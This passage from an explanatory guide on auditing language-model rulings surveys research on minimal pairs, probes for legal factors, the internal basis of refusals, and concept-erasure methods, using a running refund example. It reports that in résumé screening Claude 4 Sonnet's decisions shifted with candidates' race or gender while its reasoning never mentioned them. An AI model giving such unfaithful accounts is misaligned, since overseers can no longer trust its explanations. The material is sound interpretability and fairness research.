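The studies so far tested mainly for changes in rulings that shouldn't happen. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, also tested whether rulings change when they should. Across five experiments with 13 models, they separated a rule's text from its purpose, as Fuller did with his truck on a pedestal. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A noisy dog violates both the text and the purpose, a well-behaved service dog violates only the text, and a squawking parrot violates only the purpose.

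In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Half of the cases were already online, and the researchers wrote the rest after the models' training data ended. The rule's text and purpose affected every model's ratings in both the old and new cases. People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected, and so did all four models. The models can't have copied that pattern from published answers to the new cases, but they may still have recognised the type of problem, since the new restaurant rule closely resembles the old one.

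A second experiment used four newer models, four versions of the instructions and a rating scale that sometimes ran backwards. These changes affected the ratings, but text and purpose still mattered under all of them. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775.

However, a high correlation does not guarantee agreement about hard cases. In the table below, the two columns of ratings have a correlation of 0.8, even though the hypothetical model's ratings are the opposite of people's in both cases where text and purpose conflict.

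| Case | Violates text | Violates purpose | People (invented) | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Quiet service dog | Yes | No | 5 | 3 |
| Squawking parrot | No | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Lunch with a friend | No | No | 1 | 1 |

The easy cases at the top and bottom produce most of the correlation. The real models did better than this invented one, because text generally counted for more than purpose in their ratings, as it did in people's. But averages over many runs can follow a rule closely while individual rulings still vary with the wording.

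Another pair of experiments added a truly irrelevant instruction. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its text when they must wait fifteen seconds. Nunes and colleagues gave models reminders of these time limits, although each model was meant to answer with a single number and so had no more time to think in one condition than in the other. The reminders did not change the rulings of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro 1.5 classified someone who violated only the text as having broken the rule 70% of the time when told to reflect and 54% when told to hurry. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 98% and 89%. The reminders also changed the rulings of all four newer models, though not all in the way people's rulings change.

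These results are compatible with the large flip rates in the other studies. A model can weigh the right considerations and still decide close cases on a surface cue, as the refund model did when it lowered severity for misspellings.

### What a steady ruling can hide

A model can give the same ruling on every minimal pair for a bad reason. In the scenario about data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered the customer's question directly, however serious the request was. Libert and colleagues also changed the facts so that the right choice was clear. In some versions, the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online, so everyone involved wanted the model to send the link. The model often gave the details anyway. Across all the versions with a clear answer, its score corresponds to making the right choice about 72% of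 the time, while a model that always disclosed would get 50%. A test that used only paraphrases would have made this behavior look like a firm and sensible policy.

Two influences can also cancel out. Imagine a refund model that lowers a letter's score by 2 for spelling mistakes, which it treats as a sign of carelessness, but raises it by 2 if the letter also mentions pain, because it then treats the mistakes as a sign of distress too. An auditor who tested only letters about painful illnesses would see no effect from spelling mistakes, even after sampling each letter a thousand times. A customer writing about a flooded house would still lose 2 points for the same mistakes, and the auditor would find this only by including letters that don't mention pain.

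The opposite error is to blame a surface cue when the edit changed something relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to check 100 of their edited dilemmas for unintended changes. One flagged 19 and the other flagged 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they shared only one, so between them they flagged 26. Both agreed, though, that the core conflict had survived in every case. In a post about body image, the editing model removed a supposedly inessential sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight. Similarly, a spelling mistake in the date on a refund letter can make it unclear how late the customer wrote, which would give the model a legitimate reason to rule differently.

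## Does the model represent the considerations that matter, and does its ruling use them?

When the refund model grants a refund to a customer who spent three weeks in hospital, it may be responding to the severity of the illness, or it may have learned to grant a refund whenever a letter contains the word "hospital". The ruling is the same either way, so the auditor needs to check whether the model represents the severity of the illness and, if it does, whether the ruling depends on it.

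### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret disputes

In an American trade-secret case, one company typically accuses another of taking its confidential information. Researchers in AI and law have a catalogue, known as CATO, of 26 factors for such cases. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, a plaintiff has a stronger case if it took security measures and a weaker one if it disclosed the information in a public forum.

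Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether these factors can be read from the activations of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Real cases mix many factors, so they had an AI model write passages of two to four sentences that each illustrated one factor, in a variety of industries and styles. The passage for one factor, "no security measures", describes a genetics company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. A second AI model labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the labels confirmed the intended factor and any other factor in it followed from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. Human judgments made without seeing the labels matched them on 217 of 220 passages.

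The researchers ran the passages through each model and averaged the activations over the words of each passage. They then trained a probe for each factor on about half of the passages and tested it on the rest. They scored the probes by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random passage without it. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two passages with the factor, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two without it. It orders three of the four pairs correctly but ranks the 0.6 passage below the 0.7 one, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

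For every factor in every model, the AUC at the best of three layers was between 0.998 and 1.000. Single features of a sparse autoencoder also carried much of this information. The best feature for each factor had an AUC above 0.86 in all three models, with a median of about 0.96 or 0.97. Combining five features raised the AUC for the weakest factor above 0.96, while five random features averaged less than 0.58.

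A probe with a high AUC can still make many mistakes in practice, because each factor is absent from most passages. The test set held roughly 135 passages with each factor and 3,800 without it. A feature with an AUC of 0.96 might flag nine in ten of the passages that have the factor and one in ten of those that don't. It would flag about 120 passages correctly and 380 wrongly.

### Facts or phrases?

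Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, without the models' activations, and its AUC was nearly perfect too. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the phrases that usually accompany a factor, even if the model doesn't represent the legally important fact. Zhang and Ashley accept that their experiment can't distinguish detecting those phrases from detecting a representation of the fact.

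Two of the factors show why this matters. One is that the information *could be* reverse-engineered, for instance by taking the product apart, and the other is that the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best single one for both factors, so it may respond to reverse engineering as a topic. Its AUC for the second factor is nonetheless 0.951. Passages about what could be reverse-engineered make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for that factor, so a feature that did not distinguish the two factors, but made no other mistakes, would still have an AUC of about 0.98.

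The probes that used the full activations must have separated the two factors fairly well, since an AUC of 0.998 leaves little room for confusing them. But they may have done it by detecting words like "could". A stricter test would change the facts and keep the wording, as in this invented passage:

> Halden took the pump apart and learned how it worked. Brook could have done the same. Halden is the defendant.

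If the last sentence names Brook instead, the defendant has not reverse-engineered anything. If an auditor shuffled the names across many such passages, a word-counting classifier could only guess, so a probe that still succeeded would have to be detecting who did what. Zhang and Ashley propose similar tests for future work, such as passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. For the refund rule, the auditor could compare "I spent three weeks in hospital with a broken hip" with "I spent three weeks in hospital training the new nurses".

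Even a probe that passed this test would not show whether the model uses the factors in its ruling. Zhang and Ashley never asked the models to decide a case, so there were no rulings to examine.

### What a refusal depends on

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it is in effect applying a rule against causing harm. The same model can usually also classify actions as morally wrong or not. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated whether refusals and these moral classifications depend on the same information.

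The main experiments used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released copies from many stages of its training. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 stages tested, including those before the model had learned to refuse requests, so moral content was available to the model throughout.

To study the decisions themselves, Reblitz-Richardson defined a direction for each as the difference between two average activations. For the refusal direction, the averages are over requests that the model refuses and requests that it carries out. For the judgment direction, they are over cases where the model is about to approve of an action and cases where it is about to disapprove. All the activations come from the same position, a formatting marker just before the model's answer.

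The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.10 for OLMo-3 and 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. Activations at this position in OLMo-3 vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, where unrelated directions often have a cosine of 0.10 or less. The result is better described as no detectable overlap than as active separation of the two decisions, which is Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation. It also doesn't show what either decision depends on, because two decisions can depend on the same facts and still produce different changes in the activations.

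The causal test used pairs of matched requests. In a typical pair, one request asks for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier words to later ones. The test swapped activations between the two requests at the heads that write to the marker position, and measured how far the reading along the refusal direction moved. It then repeated the swap with only some directions included, to measure how much of the full effect they reproduced.

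The same method would work for refunds. Suppose swapping all the activations between a letter about a broken hip and one about a mild cold lowers the first letter's score by 4 points, and swapping only the severity direction lowers it by 3. The severity swap then reproduces 75% of the full effect.

Reblitz-Richardson swapped up to 16 directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The table gives the share of the full effect that these swaps reproduced in OLMo-3. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests.

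| Moral directions swapped | Moral judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding directions beyond the third kept increasing the effect on moral judgment but not on refusal. A single direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and not on the wider moral content that the model uses for judgment. However, the harm direction leaves two-thirds of the effect on refusal in this test unexplained.

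Tracing the contributions of individual heads did not fill the gap. The most influential head supplied 11.7% of the measured contribution to the refusal direction, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten carried mainly moral content or mainly harm content.

The contrast between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. On a related measure, the moral directions reproduced 21 percentage points more of the effect on judgment than of the effect on refusal, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs.

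Another limitation is that the swaps measured movement along an internal direction, not whether the model refused. In a separate test that counted refusals, OLMo-3 refused 62 of 100 harmful requests normally and 74 when Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from its activations. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The judgment direction affected refusals even though it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. It is unclear whether this happened because refusals use moral judgment or because the edit disturbed something else close to the refusal mechanism.

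### Other models, other answers

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals appear to depend on much more than the harm direction. Swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. These figures come from the twelfth layer, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that other layers would have been reasonable choices.

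In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal, compared with 38% for harm alone. Refusal seems to use more than the harm cue, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it uses as much moral content as judgment does. While GPT-OSS-20B was reasoning about a request, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the moral content unrelated to harm. Nobody has yet done the swapping test on this model, so these figures show only a correlation and don't establish that its refusals rely on harm.

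The four models differ in size, training data and training method, so we can't say which of these caused the differences. An auditor who has tested one model should not assume that another uses the same considerations, even if a probe detects them equally well in both.

### What the most active neurons are about

An auditor might look at which parts of the model are most active during a ruling, without using a probe or an intervention. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, did this for 54 moral questions. They used a tool from the research organisation Transluce that gives each neuron (a single unit within a layer) a short AI-written description of what makes it active, and groups neurons with similar descriptions. They counted a description as ethical if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "fairness" or "harm", and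 excluded some false matches by hand.

One question was the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The largest groups of active neurons had descriptions about medicine and science, then trains, mathematics, law and the Bible. The first group about ethics came eighth. When the people on the tracks were sports fans, the largest group was about sports, and when a military order replaced the lever, it was about the military. The largest group was not about ethics for any of the 54 questions.

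Other results in the same study suggest that the model responds to the ethics of the trolley questions as well as to the trains. About 20% of the ten most active neurons in these questions had ethical descriptions, compared with about 5% of active neurons overall. This fourfold difference depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If the researchers had not counted it as ethical, the difference would have been about twofold.

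Moral vocabulary in the question doesn't explain the ranking either. An ethical neuron appeared among the top few in most trolley questions, which contain hardly any moral terms. But when the researchers asked the model to rank moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty, the highest-placed ethical neuron was 78th.

Dasdan and colleagues warn against treating a low share of ethical descriptions as evidence that ethics had little influence. A model may need medical or legal information to answer a medical or legal dilemma well, and the refund model might represent the severity of an illness through neurons about medicine. The researchers had no comparable questions without moral content, so they can't say whether 5% is high or low. The tool also combined activity from the question with activity from the model's answer, so a neuron with an ethical description may have been responding to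 the model's own words.

The study also cannot link the neurons to the verdicts. The researchers collected one response per question for each kind of data, so the neuron lists and the verdicts come from different runs of the model. They did not test whether changing a neuron's activity would change the verdict. They present their account of how a question's topic shapes the model's moral reasoning as a hypothesis for such experiments to test.

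### Interventions that change too much

An intervention can show that a model uses some neurons without showing what it uses them for. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most to seven tasks, three of them legal. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation, which estimates how much the probability would fall without the neuron. They then set the activations of the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero.

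After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice task from an English-language legal benchmark fell from 53.4% to zero. A model that had lost only its knowledge of law would still guess some answers correctly, so the edit had probably stopped it from answering properly at all. In two Qwen3 models, removing the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others.

Onami and colleagues compared these results with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons. They report that this left performance almost unchanged, but Llama's score on the same legal task rose by 11 points, and Qwen3-8B's score on a Swiss law exam rose from 14.2% to 43.6%. Because removing random neurons can change results this much, an auditor who removed some neurons and found that the refund model's rulings changed would learn very little about severity.

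Showing that the ruling uses a consideration requires an intervention, because a probe shows only that the consideration is available to the model. The auditor could start with the letter from the customer with the broken hip, whose refund the model grants. They would then replace only that letter's value along the severity direction with the value from the letter about training nurses, and check that random changes of the same size don't change the ruling. If the model now refuses the refund, its ruling depended on severity. If it still grants the refund, it may be relying on the word "hospital", even though a probe can read severity perfectly from its activations.

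## Does the ruling change when an irrelevant feature is erased inside the model?

An auditor can also intervene on the model to test whether a ruling depends on a surface cue such as spelling. In concept erasure, the auditor removes the cue from the model's activations. A ruling that doesn't depend on spelling should then stay the same, provided that the edit removes nothing else.

An auditor can correct the spelling in the letter itself, but other cues are hard to remove from a text. A customer's ethnic background might show in their name, address, turns of phrase or the school they mention, and an auditor who deleted all of these could also delete part of the customer's excuse. If the model combines these hints into a single direction, the auditor can remove that direction without finding every hint.

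### From repeated projections to LEACE

Early methods found and removed directions associated with a property, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) recounts. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can detect the property along another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats both steps until new probes can no longer detect the property.

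In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to study what language models rely on, a method they called amnesic probing. They removed grammatical information from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They could attribute the decline to grammar only if it was larger than the decline from removing the same number of random directions.

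Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed how to erase a property in a single step. A linear classifier gives each activation a score, which is a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. The average score of the misspelled letters is therefore the score of their average activation. If misspelled and clean letters have the same average activation, every linear classifier gives the two groups the same average score. Belrose and colleagues proved that in this case, and only in this case, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, where "better" refers to the loss functions that researchers use to train classifiers. Their edit makes the averages equal:

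r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation over all letters. W stretches and squeezes the space until the activations vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the stretching. Subtracting the result from x removes the correlation. For a property with two values, such as clean and misspelled, this removes only one direction. LEACE moves the activations the least, in mean squared distance, of any linear edit that makes the average activation the same for every value of the property.

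*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the 2021 study with both methods. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any edit. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Property removed | INLP | Random edits matching INLP | LEACE | Random edits matching LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
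| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random edits did more damage than INLP, so BERT's poor performance after INLP is no evidence that it had been using those properties. The original study had found that INLP did more damage than random edits for all three. INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, and BERT's activations contain only 768 numbers, so little of the activations can have been left. LEACE always did more damage than its random equivalent, and BERT could still mostly predict words afterwards.

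Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct grammatical labels to see whether its performance would recover. Accuracy rose above 96% for every property erased with LEACE, but reached only 87% after INLP had removed grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other useful information.

### Moving every letter to the same reading

Affine concept editing is a simpler relative of LEACE. It takes a direction u of length 1 and shifts each activation v until its reading along u equals a fixed value b:

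v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the reading of v along u. The value of b is usually halfway between the average readings of the two groups. Imagine a new refund model in which misspelling varies along u = (0.6, 0.8). Clean letters have an average reading of 1 and misspelled letters an average of 3, so b is 2. A very badly spelled letter produces the activation v = (5, 5), and the auditor edits it as follows:

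1. Take the reading: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.
2. Subtract b: 7 − 2 = 5.
3. Multiply u by the result: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).
4. Subtract that from v: (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1).

After the edit, the activation's reading along u is 2, the same as every other letter's. Its reading along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 1. Setting the misspelling reading to 0 would also have made all letters equal, but at a lower level than a typical clean letter's, and the model might rarely have encountered readings that low.

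### Names and colleges on résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used affine editing on models that screen job applicants. They changed the names on 111 real résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

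The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about 2 percentage points or less in four open models, and close to zero in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Gaps reached 12 points, and Mistral Small 24B's rose from 2 to 11. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

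The three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but no measurable gap when they reasoned first. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gap back even with reasoning. An auditor should test a refund model with the shop's full prompt, because a shortened version could hide an effect that customers would experience.

The models still showed bias when names were removed. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

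The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black candidates and women. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Random variation may explain some of these changes, but it would not consistently favour the same groups.

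Karvonen and Marks made the internal edit on the four open models because it requires access to activations. They found the race and gender directions using short invented scenarios that put different people in the same situation, such as a hiring or lending decision. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction, at every word position in every layer.

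The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked on the college résumés, even though the race directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges. Differences in the colleges' prestige are a less likely explanation, because removing a direction built from those other scenarios would probably not remove an effect of prestige.

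The edit cost some general ability, which Karvonen and Marks measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

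Erasing a feature can close a gap between groups and still leave some individual rulings wrong. The refund model subtracts misspelling from severity and grants a refund if the score is at least 3, so it refused a letter with severity 4 and misspelling 2. If an auditor sets every letter's misspelling to 1, this letter scores 3 and the customer gets the refund. But a clean letter with severity 3.5 drops from 3.5 to 2.5, and its writer loses the refund because of spelling mistakes they never made. An auditor can avoid this by setting misspelling to its value in clean letters, and should check changes in individual rulings as well as group averages.

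### When the same profile becomes a list

A direction that works in one prompt may not work in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names.

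Nguyen and Tan searched for a part of Gemma's activations that represented race. They trained a method to find a part that could be swapped between two applicants with the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. The part it found used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and in admissions, swapping it produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

The bias score measures how much decisions on the same qualifications varied with race, on a scale from 0 to 50. In admissions, replacing each applicant's race component with the average over all applicants reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8, and deleting the component reduced it to 2.6. In hiring, averaging also reduced bias, but deletion made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions made it reject everyone in both tasks. A model that rejects everyone gets a bias score of 0, so acceptance rates need checking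 too.

The race component from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But it failed when Nguyen and Tan changed the admissions profile from a paragraph to a bulleted list. Averaging the component cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%, and deleting it cut the rate to zero.

Karvonen and Marks had better results when they transferred directions from invented scenarios to real résumés. Their models were several times larger, and they edited one direction for each attribute throughout the model, instead of 500 dimensions at one position in one layer. We can't tell which of these differences mattered. A shop that changes the layout of its refund form will probably have to repeat the test.

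### What an unchanged ruling can miss

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives two requirements for an edit. It should be complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, leaving other properties unchanged. If the edit is incomplete, the auditor may conclude that the model doesn't use spelling when it still does.

LEACE can leave behind information that a non-linear calculation could use. Suppose two misspelled letters have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two clean ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers in each activation gives 1 for the misspelled letters and −1 for the clean ones. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The later layers of a language model make non-linear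 calculations, so they could recover the difference.

A linear score can also lead to different rulings after LEACE, because a ruling depends on a threshold. Say the edited model scores two clean letters 3 and 3, and two misspelled letters 1 and 5. The averages are equal, but if a refund requires a score of 3, the model grants refunds for both clean letters and only one misspelled letter. Karvonen and Marks's version doesn't guarantee equal averages, because dividing by the standard deviations generally tilts their direction away from the difference between the two groups, so some of that difference remains.

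Two groups can have the same average representation overall and still differ within a category. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then had a classifier predict each person's profession. They measured how much more often the classifier recognised the professions of one gender than the other. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women overall, but not for male and female nurses. Similarly, misspelled and clean letters could have the same average overall but different averages among letters about hospital stays.

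Stronger methods try to remove non-linear traces too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* and tracked how much useful information was lost as it erased a property. The loss was smaller with representations from more capable models, which keep different properties more separate. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased property became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can defeat every non-linear classifier without destroying useful content, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

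If an auditor edits only one layer, later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore use a method they call concept scrubbing, which edits every layer from first to last and computes each edit from the activations that reach that layer after the earlier edits.

### Removing the excuse along with the spelling

The choice of erasure method can also change the result substantially. Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B and measured the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Someone who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

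The letters an auditor uses to find the direction can also make an edit misleading. Suppose people with serious illnesses tend to make more spelling mistakes. In an invented collection, misspelled letters average 5 for severity and 2 for misspelling, while correctly spelled letters average 3 and 0. The groups differ by 2 on both properties, so the direction between their averages is an equal mixture of severity and misspelling. Moving each letter along this direction to the midpoint makes its severity and misspelling readings add up to 5.

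For example, a letter might have severity 3 and misspelling 4, which sum to 7. The edit subtracts 1 from each reading, leaving severity 2 and misspelling 3. The table shows the result for two models that require a score of 3 to grant a refund.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Effect on ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses severity alone | 3 (grant) | 2 (refuse) | Changes |
| Subtracts misspelling from severity | −1 (refuse) | −1 (refuse) | None |

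The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model that ignores spelling depends on it and that the model that penalises misspelling does not. The edit would leave the second model's score unchanged for every letter, because it always changes severity and misspelling by the same amount. LEACE would fail in the same way here, since it also shifts activations along the line between the group averages.

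The auditor can avoid this problem by finding the direction from minimal pairs. The two groups then have the same severity, so the difference between their averages reflects only the spelling.

Even an edit in the right direction can produce an activation unlike any that occurred in training. If clean letters always give a misspelling reading near 1 and misspelled letters give one near 3, then no real letter gives a reading of 2, and we can't be sure how the model will behave when an edit sets the reading there. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender readings to zero worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which may make the model more sensitive to such edits. A change in the ruling could therefore mean that the edit disrupted the model rather than that the model had used the property.

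### How well does erasure measure an effect?

We can check erasure's estimates only where we know the true effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, created such cases by writing out a causal model in which, for example, a disease leads to certain symptoms. GPT-4o turned each set of symptoms into a post for a medical forum. The researchers then changed one symptom and had GPT-4o write the post again with the same imagined author and story outline. The difference between a diagnostic model's outputs on the two posts is the true effect of that symptom on the model. Such pairs are called structural counterfactuals.

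LEACE estimated these effects poorly, with an average error of 0.65 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.36 for the best method. It ordered the effects of two changes correctly 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the best method did so 75% of the time. The best method matches a post with the most similar existing post in which the symptom has the other value, then compares the model's outputs on the two.

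Erasure did better at finding which symptoms mattered overall. For one model, it correctly identified two of the three most influential symptoms. It may therefore be more useful for testing whether spelling affects refund decisions in general than for measuring how much spelling affected one customer's decision. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the medical posts, where removing a symptom clearly means that the patient doesn't have it. The meaning of removing someone's age is less clear.

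### Noticing a cue in order to ignore it

Erasure can show that a ruling depends on a property, but not how the model uses it. A model might need to represent a property to avoid being biased by it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this by comparing Llama 3 base models with aligned versions, which Meta had trained further to behave safely and helpfully.

In one kind of test, the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%. But when the researchers asked directly whether such associations were right, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model only 8.1%.

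To find out why, Sun and colleagues looked at the activations of the 8-billion-parameter models. In the word-matching test, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" more as colours than as races, while the base model represented both meanings about equally. The researchers then replaced the aligned model's activations for the two words with activations from a phrase clearly about race. This reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to read the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards against racism work only if it represents the input as being about race.

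The original result could also mean that the model took "black" to be a colour and matched it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, which is not a judgement about people. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could take it as racial. Their experiments cover only one pair of ambiguous words in one family of models, so they don't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial gaps by removing information about race.

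In the refund case, too, a model might correct for bad writing, so that a clumsy account of an illness counts as much as a fluent one. If the auditor erased the model's representation of misspelling, the model would stop making this correction and might refuse the refund. The auditor would be right that the ruling depended on spelling but wrong to conclude that the model penalized misspelling. To tell a correction from a penalty, the auditor would have to trace the path from the spelling to the ruling.

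### Controls for an erasure test

Removing one random direction is too weak a control for an erasure test, because an activation's component along that direction is small, typically 1/64 of the activation's length in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The auditor should instead measure how far the spelling edit moves each activation, and move the activation the same distance in a random direction.

Testing one random direction or one layer isn't enough either. When Nguyen and Tan deleted 500 random dimensions from the twelfth layer of their hiring model, it rejected every applicant. When they did the same at the eleventh layer, it accepted about 71%, slightly more than without any edit.

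The auditor also needs to erase a feature that should matter, such as the severity of the customer's illness. The refund model should then have trouble distinguishing a customer in intensive care from one with a mild cold, and many of its rulings should change. If they don't, the edit may not be reaching the part of the model that determines the ruling, and the spelling edit may not be reaching it either.

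The table gives invented results for four models, each with a noise floor of 3%.

| Model | Rulings changed by erasing spelling | By random pushes of equal size | By erasing severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 3% | 45% |
| C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Model A gives the best evidence that spelling doesn't matter, though non-linear traces of it could still affect the model's rulings. Model B depends on spelling or on something the edit removed with it. The auditor can investigate further by correcting the spelling in the letters themselves and checking whether the same rulings change. Model C's results provide no evidence about spelling, because even erasing severity had no effect. Model D changes many rulings after any edit of this size, so the auditor can't attribute its 40% to spelling.

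An edit may also change the model's behaviour in ways that these rates don't capture. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that looks for such changes. It collects written answers from the original and modified models, has another model suggest how they differ, and tests each suggestion on new answers. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personalities, the system identified it in every run. They have also used it on models with edited knowledge and on models trained to forget information, but not yet on concept erasure. An auditor could use it to check, for instance, whether the edited refund model had also become curt with customers.

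## By what route inside the model does an irrelevant cue reach the ruling?

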